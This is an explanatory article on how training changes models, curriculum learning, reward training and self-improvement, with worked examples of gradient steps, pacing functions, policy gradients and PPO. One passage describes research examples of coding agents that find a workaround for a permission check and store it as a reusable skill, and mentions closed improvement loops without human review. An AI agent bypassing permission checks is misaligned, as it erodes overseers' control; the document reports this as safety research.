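# Curriculum Learning, Reinforcement Learning and Self-Improvement in Machine Learning Systems

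## How training changes a model and what counts as self-improvement

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs acquire skills from data or practice rather than from hand-written rules. Curriculum learning, reinforcement learning and self-improvement are ideas about how to supply that practice. In curriculum learning, developers order the training tasks, usually from easy to hard. In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Self-improvement is a looser term for arrangements in which a system supplies part of what improves it, whether answers to learn from, problems to practise on, grades or new program code.

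Curriculum learning, reinforcement learning and self-improvement overlap in the language models behind current chatbots and coding agents. A developer may use rewards to train a model on mathematics problems, move to harder problems as the model improves, and have the model write some of the problems. People could describe any part of this as the model training itself, but that phrase doesn't specify what the developer does and what the model does. Separating their roles requires some knowledge of what training physically changes.

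### Weights and the gradient step

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. It takes in text, a picture or a game position as a list of numbers and combines these with its weights over many layers to produce a result. A large language model has billions of weights. Given a stretch of text, it produces a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A chatbot writes its reply by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Before training, the weights are random, so the model produces random text.

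Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the wanted one. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and certainty costs nothing. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight rose by a tiny amount. These slopes, one for each weight, make up the gradient. A gradient step moves every weight a short way against its slope:

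new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that developers choose. Suppose a model has a single weight of 2, which it multiplies by its input, and the right output for an input of 2 is 6. The model outputs 4. With the squared error as the loss, the loss is 4 and the slope is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8. A learning rate of 0.05 takes the weight from 2 to 2.4, which raises the output to 4.8 and reduces the loss to 1.44. A learning rate of 0.25 would have taken the weight to 4 and the output to 8, leaving the loss at 4, so the steps have to be small. A language model's training program adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way, using the average loss over a batch of text, and repeats the step many thousands of times.

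### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reward

Developers currently pretrain models on large bodies of human text, then fine-tune them in several stages, some of which use reinforcement learning, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level.

Pretraining uses the next-token loss on whatever text the developer has collected. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each point is the token that comes next. This produces a base model, which continues the text it receives and has no particular tendency to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on examples applies the same loss to a much smaller set of requests with good answers, which developers assemble. The gradient steps raise the probability of those answers token by token.

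Reinforcement learning uses no written target. The training program gives the model a prompt, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23, and samples several answers. An evaluator, meaning whatever judges that one output or version is better than another, gives each answer a score, called the reward. For this problem, a few lines of code can give 1 to every answer that ends in 391 and 0 to the rest. Methods called policy gradients then use a gradient step to make the tokens of the rewarded answers more probable. A "policy" is a model seen as a rule that gives each possible action or answer a probability.

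Where the training data comes from matters a good deal for self-improvement. Examples for pretraining and fine-tuning usually exist before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so if every attempt at a problem fails, it has no successful attempt to learn from. It also gets less feedback, often a single number for an answer of a thousand tokens, whereas a written example supplies a correct token at every position. Developers nonetheless devote a lot of computing power to reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the stages after general pretraining, which often use synthetic reinforcement learning tasks and carefully selected data, have started to match and overtake pretraining in computing power used.

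### The training run sits outside the model

A training run is a program that people write, configure and start. For each batch of data, it runs the model, computes the loss or collects the rewards, calculates the gradient and overwrites the weights, periodically saving a copy. The program treats the weights as data, much as an editing program treats a photograph, and nothing in the model's own calculation writes to them. People decide which data to use, what counts as a good answer, how large the steps are and when to stop. Even when a model writes its own training examples, it only produces text, which the training program then uses to change the weights.

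When a training run ends, developers copy the weights to the machines that serve users, where the weights normally stay fixed. Answering a question only requires computing an output from the input, without a gradient. There is usually no way to compute a loss either, because nobody has given the system the right answer. Keeping the weights fixed also has practical benefits. Many people use the same weights, so an update from one conversation would affect all the others. Developers test a particular set of weights before release, and their results would stop applying to a model that kept changing. Gradient steps on a narrow stream of new material can also damage older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

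A model's output can change a great deal while its weights stay fixed, because earlier turns of a conversation, retrieved documents and saved notes all enter the calculation as input. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 research papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) identify a separate family of methods, called test-time training, that do change the weights during deployment in response to the current query or session. Even in these methods, a procedure that developers built around the model carries out the update.

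### A definition and four questions

Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or of its own outputs, where some evaluator determines what "better" means. The requirement to take part is easy to meet. A model that rereads its draft and corrects a slip meets it, as does an agent that rewrites its own program. The evaluator requirement is more demanding, because a change counts as an improvement only if the new version is compared with the old one and does better on the evaluator's measure. If that measure is a set of coding tests, the improved system passes more of those tests but may not write better software.

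The definition covers so many cases that telling them apart requires four more questions. What changes? Where does the signal come from? Who or what applies the change? Does the change persist, and does it make later improvement easier?

Self-improvement may change only a single output, which the model drafts, criticises and revises while its weights stay fixed. It may also change the weights, or the scaffold, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn a model into an agent, a system that acts, observes the result and acts again. Much of the literature calls the scaffold a "harness". Because a scaffold consists of ordinary files, an agent with permission to edit files can edit its own scaffold. A system can also work on the evaluator that judges it, or on the research process that produces the next system. Genewein and colleagues add improvement through the division of labour,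 in which specialised agents free up resources, the group reinvests them, and the collective gets better at its work, possibly without any change to an individual model.

The most important property of the signal is how hard it is to fool. A verifier is an evaluator that checks correctness by a fixed procedure, such as running code or checking a proof. Chen and colleagues rank the options from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, tests and other feedback from running code, learned judges such as a second language model, and the model's own confidence in its answer. They use the word "verifier" more narrowly, only for checkers with a guarantee of soundness. This excludes test suites, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Across the papers they surveyed, loops with stronger checks tended to show stronger improvement. They present this as a qualitative pattern,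 and nobody has quantified it.

The system that proposes a change to a model can be different from the one that applies it. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods partly by who forms the update: the agent being improved, a separate teacher, or both together. It lists SEAL, a method in which a language model generates material for its own fine-tuning, under "Self", although a fine-tuning program carries out the update that the model forms. Chen and colleagues classify systems first by what changes and second by who permits the change. A person may review each change, a person may audit outcomes while an automatic signal drives the loop, or the loop may be closed, with no human review. Almost everything they surveyed falls in the second group. Their closest example of a closed loop is a system that launched its own post-training runs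 on a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks, within an objective that people had set.

In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) illustrate persistence with two coding agents that find the same workaround for a permission check. Both behave the same way during the first task, but one retains nothing afterward, while the other stores the workaround as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task, and applies the skill in later work. A model trained on that work may also learn the workaround. Gong and colleagues therefore distinguish local improvement within an episode, persistent adaptation that carries over into later interactions, and recursive development, in which the system modifies the procedures that generate, judge or admit future updates. Most systems that researchers have built adapt persistently, but far fewer modify their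 update procedures.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a machine that improves machines is much older than language models. The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a widely quoted passage, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's machine designs successors rather than editing itself, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

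Good's argument does not fully support its conclusion, because a machine that can design a better one may improve on itself only slightly. If each generation adds less than the one before, the sequence can continue forever and still level off. J. S. Hall makes a related point. If people can build an artificial mind equal to a human one, that mind could build another of the same level, but it does not follow that either the people or the machine can improve themselves without limit. Yudkowsky placed Good's paragraph at the start of an analysis under the heading "Growth Rates of Cognitive Reinvestment", which frames the explosion as a question of how much additional intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

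Yudkowsky also coined the term "seed AI", according to *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong. The term refers to a general AI that would rewrite its own source code and so serve as the starting point for further rounds of improvement. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) credit him with defining recursive self-improvement as improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

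In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the kinds of software that might count as self-improving, and Zhang and colleagues summarise his scheme as a scale. The lowest level, self-modification, covers programs that alter their code without necessarily getting better at anything, such as a computer virus that keeps changing its form. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement also improves the system's ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current language models and agents in the weak category and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

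### How papers from 2026 draw the line

Zhou and colleagues set a lower threshold, counting a system as recursively self-improving if it modifies itself, keeps the modification, and uses the revised system both for its tasks and for producing further modifications. An agent that reorganises its notes after every job can meet this test, and their survey includes methods of that kind. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement and has no fixed external reference. Under their definition, an agent that rewrites its own code but faces the same benchmark in every round is performing bounded self-refinement.

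Genewein and colleagues take the widest view of the "self" in self-improvement. They use the term for AI facilitating the research and development that leads to better AI systems, which then facilitate more of it. In a footnote they add that the "self" is purely structural, meaning that the process refers back to itself, and that "auto-improvement" would do as well. On this reading, no individual model has to change. If one model helps write the training code for the next, that counts as a round of self-improvement even if the first model's weights stay the same. This is close to what Good described in 1965, and quite different from a program rewriting itself.

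Whether recursive self-improvement already exists depends a good deal on the definition. Many working systems meet the definition used by Zhou and colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues apply a stricter one and find no convincing case in deployment. Under the strict definition, each change must also increase the system's capacity to make further improvements. Good's conclusion requires this definition, since an intelligence explosion needs the improver itself to get better. Self-improvement is then the broader category that includes recursive self-improvement.

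The survey by Chen and colleagues gives some idea of where researchers have put their effort. It assigns 393 papers to improvement during deployment, 340 to improvement through training, 318 to evaluators, 139 to automated research, and 60 to theory, limits and safety. The distinctions in this taxonomy are useful regardless of the counts, which deserve only moderate trust. Keyword rules did much of the sorting, and a single annotator made the classifications and corrections, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed. Chen and colleagues chose 379 of the papers in a targeted second search, and they judge about 54 of those to be peripheral. About three quarters of the whole collection appeared in 2026, too recently for anyone to know which results will last. The collection also lacks work that AI companies do not publish.

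### Iteration and recursion

A self-improvement loop is iterative if it runs many times. It is recursive in the strict sense only if each round also makes the system better at improving itself. For example, an iterative system might start at 100 points on some scale of ability and gain 10 points every round, because the same outside procedure has the same effect each time. If each round also made the system better at improving itself, its gains might grow by 10 per cent per round, from 10 points to 11 and then 12.1. After three rounds the two systems would be hard to tell apart, at 130 and 133 points. The recursive system would lead by 259 to 200 after ten rounds and by 673 to 300 after twenty.

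Growth of this second kind is exponential. Genewein and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that grows, so that the quantity mathematically reaches infinity in finite time. They add that in natural finite systems, frictions typically bend such curves into an S-shape long before that point.

Recursion does not guarantee acceleration, however. Suppose the improver gets 10 per cent better each round, but each further point becomes 15 per cent harder to gain. Each round's gain is then only 1.10/1.15 times the previous one, even though the improver keeps getting better. After ten rounds the system stands at about 183, behind the one with the fixed gain, and it can never pass 330.

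A curve that bends upwards can also occur without recursion, because people may be putting more resources into the loop each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. Together, these raise effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. Much of that trend dates from years when language models could contribute little to AI research. A better test would have an early and a late version of the system each try to improve the same starting point, with the same evaluator and computing budget, and see whether the late version produces the larger gain.

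Five common arrangements look quite different from one another under the four questions. The first four in the table change weights, and in each of them a training program applies the change, however much of the data came from the model. Self-training means training a model on labels or answers that it produced itself. In self-play the model also supplies its own opponents or problems. Chen and colleagues describe recent versions in which a single base model takes two roles, one posing problems at the edge of what the other can solve. Code rewriting is the odd one out, since the agent's own edits become part of the next version. The example in Zhou and colleagues is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program and keeps an archive of the versions it has tested. (Its name comes from the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that changes its code only after proving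 that the change helps.)

| Case | What changes | Where the signal comes from | Who or what applies the change | Does it persist and make later improvement easier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard curriculum | Weights; the curriculum sets only the order or choice of tasks | Existing labels, target texts or rewards; a person or a program ranks difficulty | The training program | It persists. Early stages may make later ones easier to learn, while the training method stays the same |
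| Reward training | Weights | An evaluator that scores the model's attempts: a verifier, a learned judge or a person | The training program | It persists. A better model produces more successful attempts to learn from, under an unchanged method |
| Self-training | Weights | The model's own answers, usually after a filter such as an answer key, a test or a confidence score | The training program | It persists. Better answers become the next round's data, within the limits of the filter |
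| Self-play | Weights, in one role or several | The result of a game, or a check on answers to generated problems | The training program | It persists. Opponents or problems can get harder as the model improves, unless the loop collapses |
| Code rewriting | The scaffold; the weights usually stay fixed | Typically scores on a benchmark that people chose | The agent writes the edit; an outer program tests it and stores the new version | It persists in the saved code. The new version makes the next edit, so recursion is possible, and only a comparison of improvers can establish it |

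## Ordering training examples from easy to hard

In ordinary training, the program draws every batch at random from the whole dataset, so a hard example is as likely to appear in the first batch as in the last. Researchers use an easy-to-hard curriculum in the hope that the model will learn faster, or perform better in the end, from the same data. They have tested the idea since the early 1990s with conflicting results, partly because sorting a dataset usually changes more than the order of the examples.

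### Scoring, pacing and order

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, break a curriculum into three choices. A scoring function assigns each example a difficulty score. A pacing function, g(t), sets how many examples the program can draw from at step t. The order determines whether the easiest examples enter this pool first (a curriculum), the hardest enter first (an anti-curriculum), or examples enter at random.

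Researchers have scored difficulty in many ways. For pictures, Wu and colleagues used the loss of a reference model and the point in training from which a reference model always classifies the picture correctly. They also used the c-score, which measures how often models classify a picture correctly when it was left out of their training data. Difficulty scores for text have included sentence length, word frequency, readability formulas and the loss of a language model.

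A linear pacing function adds the same number of examples at every step:

g(t) = bN + (1 − b)N · t/(aT)

Here N is the size of the dataset, T is the number of training steps, b is the fraction of the data available at the start, and a is the fraction of training that passes before the pool includes the whole dataset. From then on, g(t) stays at N. With N = 10,000, T = 100, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the pool starts at 2,000 examples and grows by 100 a step. It holds 6,000 examples at step 40 and all 10,000 at step 80. Other pacing functions grow quickly at first and then slow down, or jump from the starting pool to the full dataset in a single step.

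Pacing also changes how often the model sees each example. If every batch has the same size, the easiest 2,000 examples in this schedule appear about 1.8 times as often as they would in ordinary training, while the hardest appear about a fifth as often. If a is greater than 1, training ends before the pool is complete. With a = 1.6, the pool reaches only 7,000 examples, so the model never trains on the hardest 3,000. A curriculum can therefore help by ordering examples better or by leaving some out. Much of the disagreement over curricula is about which of these effects an experiment measured.

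### Why easy examples might help

The idea goes back to cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman's 1993 paper *Learning and Development in Neural Networks*. Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. The network failed when he mixed simple and complex sentences from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually raised the share of complex ones. It also succeeded on the full mixture when he limited its memory at first and then extended it.

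Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues named curriculum learning in a 2009 paper, *Curriculum Learning*, and proposed an explanation for how it could help. The loss of a neural network, plotted against its weights, resembles a landscape with many valleys. Gradient steps only go downhill, so training can end in a valley where the loss is still high. The continuation method, a mathematical technique for such problems, starts with a smoothed version of the landscape that has few valleys, finds the lowest point, and follows it while gradually restoring the detail. Bengio and colleagues suggested that starting with easy examples is like starting with the smoothed landscape.

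Their definition gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how likely the program is to draw it. During training, no weight can fall, the variety of the examples in use (their entropy) has to rise, and every weight has to reach 1 by the end. A growing pool is the simple case in which every weight is either 0 or 1. The definition doesn't guarantee that the easy examples form a smoothed version of the full problem, because that depends on the data and how it is scored.

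In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained networks to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. The easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Networks that spent the first half of training on the easy set and the second half on the full range of shapes made the fewest errors on new pictures. To check whether this was only because these networks had seen extra pictures, the researchers also trained networks on both sets mixed together. Those networks did worse than the ones with the curriculum. In another experiment, a language model started with the 5,000 most common words and gained another 5,000 on each pass through the text, up to 20,000. By the end, it predicted words slightly better than a model that used the full vocabulary throughout.

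In both of these experiments, people decided in advance what was easy. Self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller introduced in 2010, leaves the choice to the learner's own loss. The training program looks for weights w and a selection v that minimise

Σ vᵢ · lossᵢ(w) − λ Σ vᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if example i is in use and 0 if it is not. (The full version adds a penalty on large weights.) Including an example adds its loss to the total and subtracts λ, so the program includes exactly those examples whose loss is below λ. If λ is 1 and three examples have losses of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, it trains on the first two. It then updates the weights, recalculates the losses, raises λ and selects again, until it has admitted all the data.

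Self-paced learning adapts to the model during training, unlike a ranking made beforehand. Developers can apply the same principle to reward training by choosing tasks according to the model's pass rate. The weakness of self-paced learning is that a high loss alone does not show whether an example is hard and instructive or has the wrong label.

### The randomly ordered pool

By 2020, some experiments had found that ordering examples from easy to hard helped, while others had found that ordering them from hard to easy worked as well or better. Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 models to try to settle the question for image classification.

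Wu and colleagues first checked whether difficulty is a stable property. Networks that train on randomly ordered data still learn some examples before others, and the researchers call this order an implicit curriculum. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using 142 combinations of network design and training method, and recorded when each network began to classify each picture correctly and reliably. Similar networks learned the pictures in a similar order, though convolutional networks (the usual design for images) differed more from simple fully connected ones. Most difficulty scores were also correlated with one another, except for the loss of a network late in training. Its correlation with the other scores fell to 0.10 or less, probably because the network had memorised the pictures and had almost no loss on any of them.

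The main experiment combined each of 180 pacing functions with three orders: easiest first, hardest first and random. The random order is a control. Its pool starts small and grows on the same schedule as the curriculum's, but examples enter it regardless of difficulty. Comparing the curriculum with this control shows whether ranking by difficulty helps, and comparing the control with standard training shows whether growing the pool helps by itself.

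The best of 180 pacing functions may score well by chance. Wu and colleagues therefore ran standard training 540 times, divided these runs into 180 groups of three, and used the average of the best group as a baseline. Many pacing functions beat the overall average of the standard runs, but none beat this baseline by a statistically significant margin. Easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orders performed about equally well. On CIFAR-10, the best average accuracy came from adding examples in random order.

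A curriculum gave no benefit at the standard training length of 35,200 steps (100 passes through the data), or even at half that length. When training was cut to 1,760 steps or to 352 steps (about one pass), easy-to-hard order beat standard training, but hard-to-easy order did not. The random pool also beat standard training at 352 steps, so part of the gain there came from training on fewer pictures.

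Curricula also helped when many labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and easy-to-hard order performed best by a wide margin at every noise level. But the best pacing functions at 20 and 60 per cent noise kept the mislabelled pictures out of the pool for the whole run. The benefit there came from selecting examples rather than ordering them, so a filter that removed the same pictures before training might have worked about as well.

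The pattern was the same in larger collections of food photographs. Wu and colleagues still warn against applying their conclusions to very different tasks, and none of these experiments used text.

### Pretraining language models in a single pass

Developers usually pretrain language models on each piece of text only once, because new text is plentiful. Short-budget image training was meant to imitate this. Using each text once also simplifies experiments on ordering, because every text in a fixed set appears equally often and only the order can differ.

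Elgaar and Amiri (2026) used this design in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, research papers and other text. Each model received the text either in random order or sorted by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, or by verb variation. Verb variation is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs, so a passage with 100 verbs, 40 of them different, scores 4. They also trained a model with 1 billion weights, but because of cost they used only the random and verb-variation orders.

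None of the orders improved accuracy across the board. The clearest benefit of sorting was more stable training in small models. In models with up to 70 million weights, random order often gave noisier gradients, meaning that they varied more from batch to batch relative to their size. When models with up to 160 million weights were trained in random order, their output layers also came to depend heavily on a few dominant patterns late in training, a sign that a small model is running out of capacity. Their loss began to rise again. Models trained on sorted examples largely avoided this.

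These advantages faded as the models grew. On a grammar test about questions such as "What did she buy?", verb-variation order beat random order by 12 to 19 percentage points in models with up to 70 million weights. The lead fell to about 1 point at 160 million weights, and at 410 million verb-variation order was 1.5 points worse than random order. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points on average.

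To test whether the sorting direction mattered, Elgaar and Amiri trained a model with 31 million weights on the verb-variation order in reverse. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was lower than with the ascending order for most of the run, and it did not show the ascending order's late advantage, so direction mattered, at least in this one model. However, the reversed model's output layer also ended up healthier than the randomly ordered model's. Some of the stability may therefore come from grouping similar texts together, in either direction.

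The sorting also grouped texts by source. Word-frequency order placed a lot of computer code from GitHub near the beginning, abstracts of medical papers around the middle and general web pages near the end. Both the kind of text and its difficulty therefore changed during training. Elgaar and Amiri say they cannot separate the two effects, and propose sorting the texts within each source to do so.

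Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained more than 200 models, most with 500 million weights and on 10 billion tokens of English web text, and used six measures of difficulty. Successful curricula matched the best accuracy of randomly ordered training in 18 to 45 per cent fewer steps. With strict easy-to-hard sorting, the advantage came mostly during the first 4 billion tokens and then narrowed. Sorting by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, even led to a drop in accuracy towards the end. Zhang and colleagues suspect that texts with the highest perplexity were often just low in quality.

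The curricula may therefore have helped by postponing bad text. For three settings in which accuracy had peaked before the end of the run, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the text that the model had read up to the peak and trained a new model on it. The shuffled text gave better results than a random sample of the whole dataset, so leaving out the hardest material helped. The same text in its original order gave even better results. This comparison somewhat favours the ordered run, because it stops at that run's best point, but it is evidence that selection and order both contributed.

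Another drawback of a strict order is that the easy examples never return, so the model may forget them. One remedy is to repeat some of them. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026), the training stages use sentences of increasing length, and each stage includes a small sample from every earlier one. The third stage is 90 per cent five-word sentences, with 5 per cent each of three-word and four-word sentences.

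Zhang and colleagues had more success when they used the curriculum only as a warm-up. They trained models on 10 billion tokens of ordered text, then on 10 billion tokens of shuffled text, and the best model did 3.5 per cent better than one trained only on shuffled text. The gain was 2.0 per cent for a model with 3 billion weights, and about 3.1 per cent when they extended a smaller model's training to 100 billion tokens.

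### Reordering a fixed set of mathematics problems

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, tested whether the order of examples matters in fine-tuning. They trained three base models, Gemma3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on the same 20,000 mathematics problems with written solutions, arranged from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or in random order. They repeated this for ten measures of difficulty, such as the number of reasoning steps, the share of the model's own attempts that succeed, and the model's confidence in each token. The data, training objective and budget stayed the same, so filtering could not have affected the results.

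No order was best for every model and benchmark. After training on shuffled data, Llama3.1-8B solved 62.5 per cent of the problems in a sample from GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. When the training examples were sorted by number of reasoning steps, it solved 60.4 per cent with the shortest solutions first and 70.9 per cent with the longest first. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the opposite order worked better for Gemma3-4B, which solved 25.8 per cent with the shortest first, 21.7 per cent with shuffled data and 19.5 per cent with the longest first. For Mistral-7B on MATH, none of the 20 sorted orders beat shuffling.

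It is hard to tell how much of this variation is real. Each benchmark score comes from 512 problems, so its margin of error is roughly 4 points either way, and Jia and colleagues report a single accuracy for each setting, without error bars. Llama's 8-point gain is larger than that margin, but it is one of the biggest among 300 comparisons with shuffled data, and that many comparisons would produce a few large differences by chance. Two sets of results for Mistral-7B, from different measures of difficulty, are identical to two decimal places on all five benchmarks, which may be a copying error.

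Jia and colleagues also describe the overall pattern in two different ways, writing in their introduction that hard-to-easy order tends to work better for harder tasks, but reporting in their results for problem difficulty that it generally does better on the simpler benchmarks. It is safest to conclude that they found no order a developer could rely on without testing it. Such a test can favour the traditional easy-to-hard order. That order gave the best results of six in *mR3* (2025), a paper on multilingual models that grade other models' answers, although on a single validation set.

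### Why the results differ

These experiments do not share a definition of "easy". Elgaar and Amiri's word-frequency order begins with the rarest words, but many passages with rare words are code or structured data, which language models predict well. Jia and colleagues' forward curriculum sorts problems by ascending confidence, so it starts where the model's confidence is lowest and is arguably hard-to-easy. Another of their measures is the variability of the model's success, p(1 − p), where p is its pass rate. This is 0 both for problems the model always solves and for problems it never solves, so an ascending order starts with a mix of trivial and impossible problems.

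Training length also matters, and is easily confused with model size. Zhang and colleagues trained their main models on about 20 tokens per weight, and their largest on about 13. Elgaar and Amiri trained their smallest model on more than 21,000 tokens per weight, and their 410-million-weight model on about 730. At 13 to 20 tokens per weight, a model is still learning quickly, and a curriculum can speed up this early learning. A very small model that has read hundreds of billions of tokens has little left to learn, and the sorted orders mainly kept it from getting worse. The two results are therefore compatible. Elgaar and Amiri's finding that the effect fades with size applies to this protection late in training, and does not rule out faster early learning in larger models.

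The gains from selection are easier to explain than the gains from order. Scrambled labels and low-quality web pages give the model something wrong or useless to learn, so leaving them out or postponing them helps. With clean data and ample training time, the image classifiers gained nothing from a curriculum. The best evidence that order has an effect by itself comes from Elgaar and Amiri's reversed run and the shuffled subsets in *Beyond Random Sampling*, but each covers only a few settings.

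The learning rate is another cause. Developers usually lower it during training, and because it multiplies every gradient step, late examples change the weights less than early ones. In an easy-to-hard curriculum, those late examples are the hardest. Zhang and colleagues kept the rate constant, whereas Wu and colleagues and Jia and colleagues lowered it gradually.

Many developers now save high-quality data for the final part of pretraining, which amounts to a curriculum by quality. Whether this helps can depend on the learning rate. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares four training runs of a small language model, using two learning rate schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last tenth of training. The extra data produced the best score when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then fell. When the rate fell smoothly throughout training,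 the same data slightly lowered the score, possibly because the updates had become too small for the model to adapt. For *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), researchers inserted the same high-quality data into different tenths of a training run. The best position depended on the training settings, and it could come well before the end when the learning rate fell in sudden steps.

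## Learning from trial-and-error reward

In the previous section's experiments, every training example came with a label or a target text, and the curriculum decided only when the model saw it. Reinforcement learning replaces the target with a score for each of the model's attempts, such as several sampled answers to 17 × 23. The training program compares each score with the average for that prompt, then takes a gradient step that makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. It samples the next batch of answers from the updated model, so the training data changes along with the weights.

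### The policy gradient

To take that step, the program must work out how the average reward would change if each weight rose slightly. It cannot differentiate the reward itself, because the code that computes it returns 1 for 391 and 0 for anything else. The policy gradient instead differentiates the probabilities of the answers, which change smoothly with the weights.

Let p(o) be the probability that the model gives answer o, and r(o) the reward for that answer. The average reward is

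J = Σ p(o) · r(o)

with the sum running over all possible answers. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient, written ∇, is

∇J = Σ r(o) · ∇p(o)

There are far too many possible answers to add up. However, the slope of a logarithm equals the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇p(o) = p(o) · ∇log p(o). Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ p(o) · r(o) · ∇log p(o)

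The right-hand side is the expected value, over the model's answers, of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability. The program can therefore estimate it by sampling answers from the model and averaging r(o) · ∇log p(o) over them. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which the usual sigmoid function converts into a 0.25 probability of answering correctly. Then ∇log p is 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. If the rewards are 1 and 0, a correct sample contributes 0.75 and a wrong one contributes nothing, so the average contribution is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

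These estimates are noisy because three samples in four contribute nothing. Subtracting a number called a baseline from every reward reduces the noise. With a baseline of 0.25, a correct sample contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a wrong one contributes −0.25 × −0.25 = 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but the variance falls from 0.105 to 0.047. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0. Researchers call the reward minus the baseline the advantage.

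### Temporal-difference learning

If a model writes nine good lines of a solution and makes a mistake in the tenth, a single baseline for the whole prompt gives all ten the same credit. A value function is more precise because it estimates the future reward the model can expect from its current state, such as a position in a game or a half-written answer.

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, trains a value function by comparing successive estimates:

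δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(current)

Here r is any reward that arrives between the two positions, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program then moves V(current) by a small fraction of δ. Suppose it rates a half-written solution at 0.40, then at 0.60 after one more line, with no reward in between. With γ = 1, δ is 0.20, and adding a tenth of δ raises the earlier estimate to 0.42, so the program learns something before the solution is finished.

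In reinforcement learning, bootstrapping means using one estimate as the target for another. The word can also mean training a model on its own answers, which is a separate idea. A temporal-difference learner bootstraps only its predictions of future reward, and still receives the rewards themselves from outside. Bista (2026) warns in *Reinforcement Learning* that an error in one prediction can still spread to others.

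One common way to compute the advantage of an action is to add up the temporal-difference errors that follow it, multiplying each by a further factor of γλ:

A = δ₁ + (γλ) · δ₂ + (γλ)² · δ₃ + …

When λ is 0, the advantage depends entirely on the next estimate. When λ and γ are both 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and the advantage is the total reward the model went on to receive minus V(current).

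### The limit that PPO puts on each update

Sampling answers is expensive, so developers would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. The formula for the policy gradient assumes, however, that the current model produced the answers, which stops being true after the first step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, note that repeated steps on the same data often change the policy so much that they ruin it. Their method, PPO, tracks the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the current policy and its probability when the program sampled it. For each action, training tries to raise

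min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip holds ρ between the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2.

If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, this quantity grows until the probability reaches 0.12 and then stays flat. The slope is then zero, so the token stops pushing its probability higher. For a negative advantage, the corresponding limit is 0.08. Taking the minimum keeps a slope if the probability has moved in the wrong direction, so later steps can correct it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the range. However, updates for other tokens change the same weights and can still move the ratio outside it.

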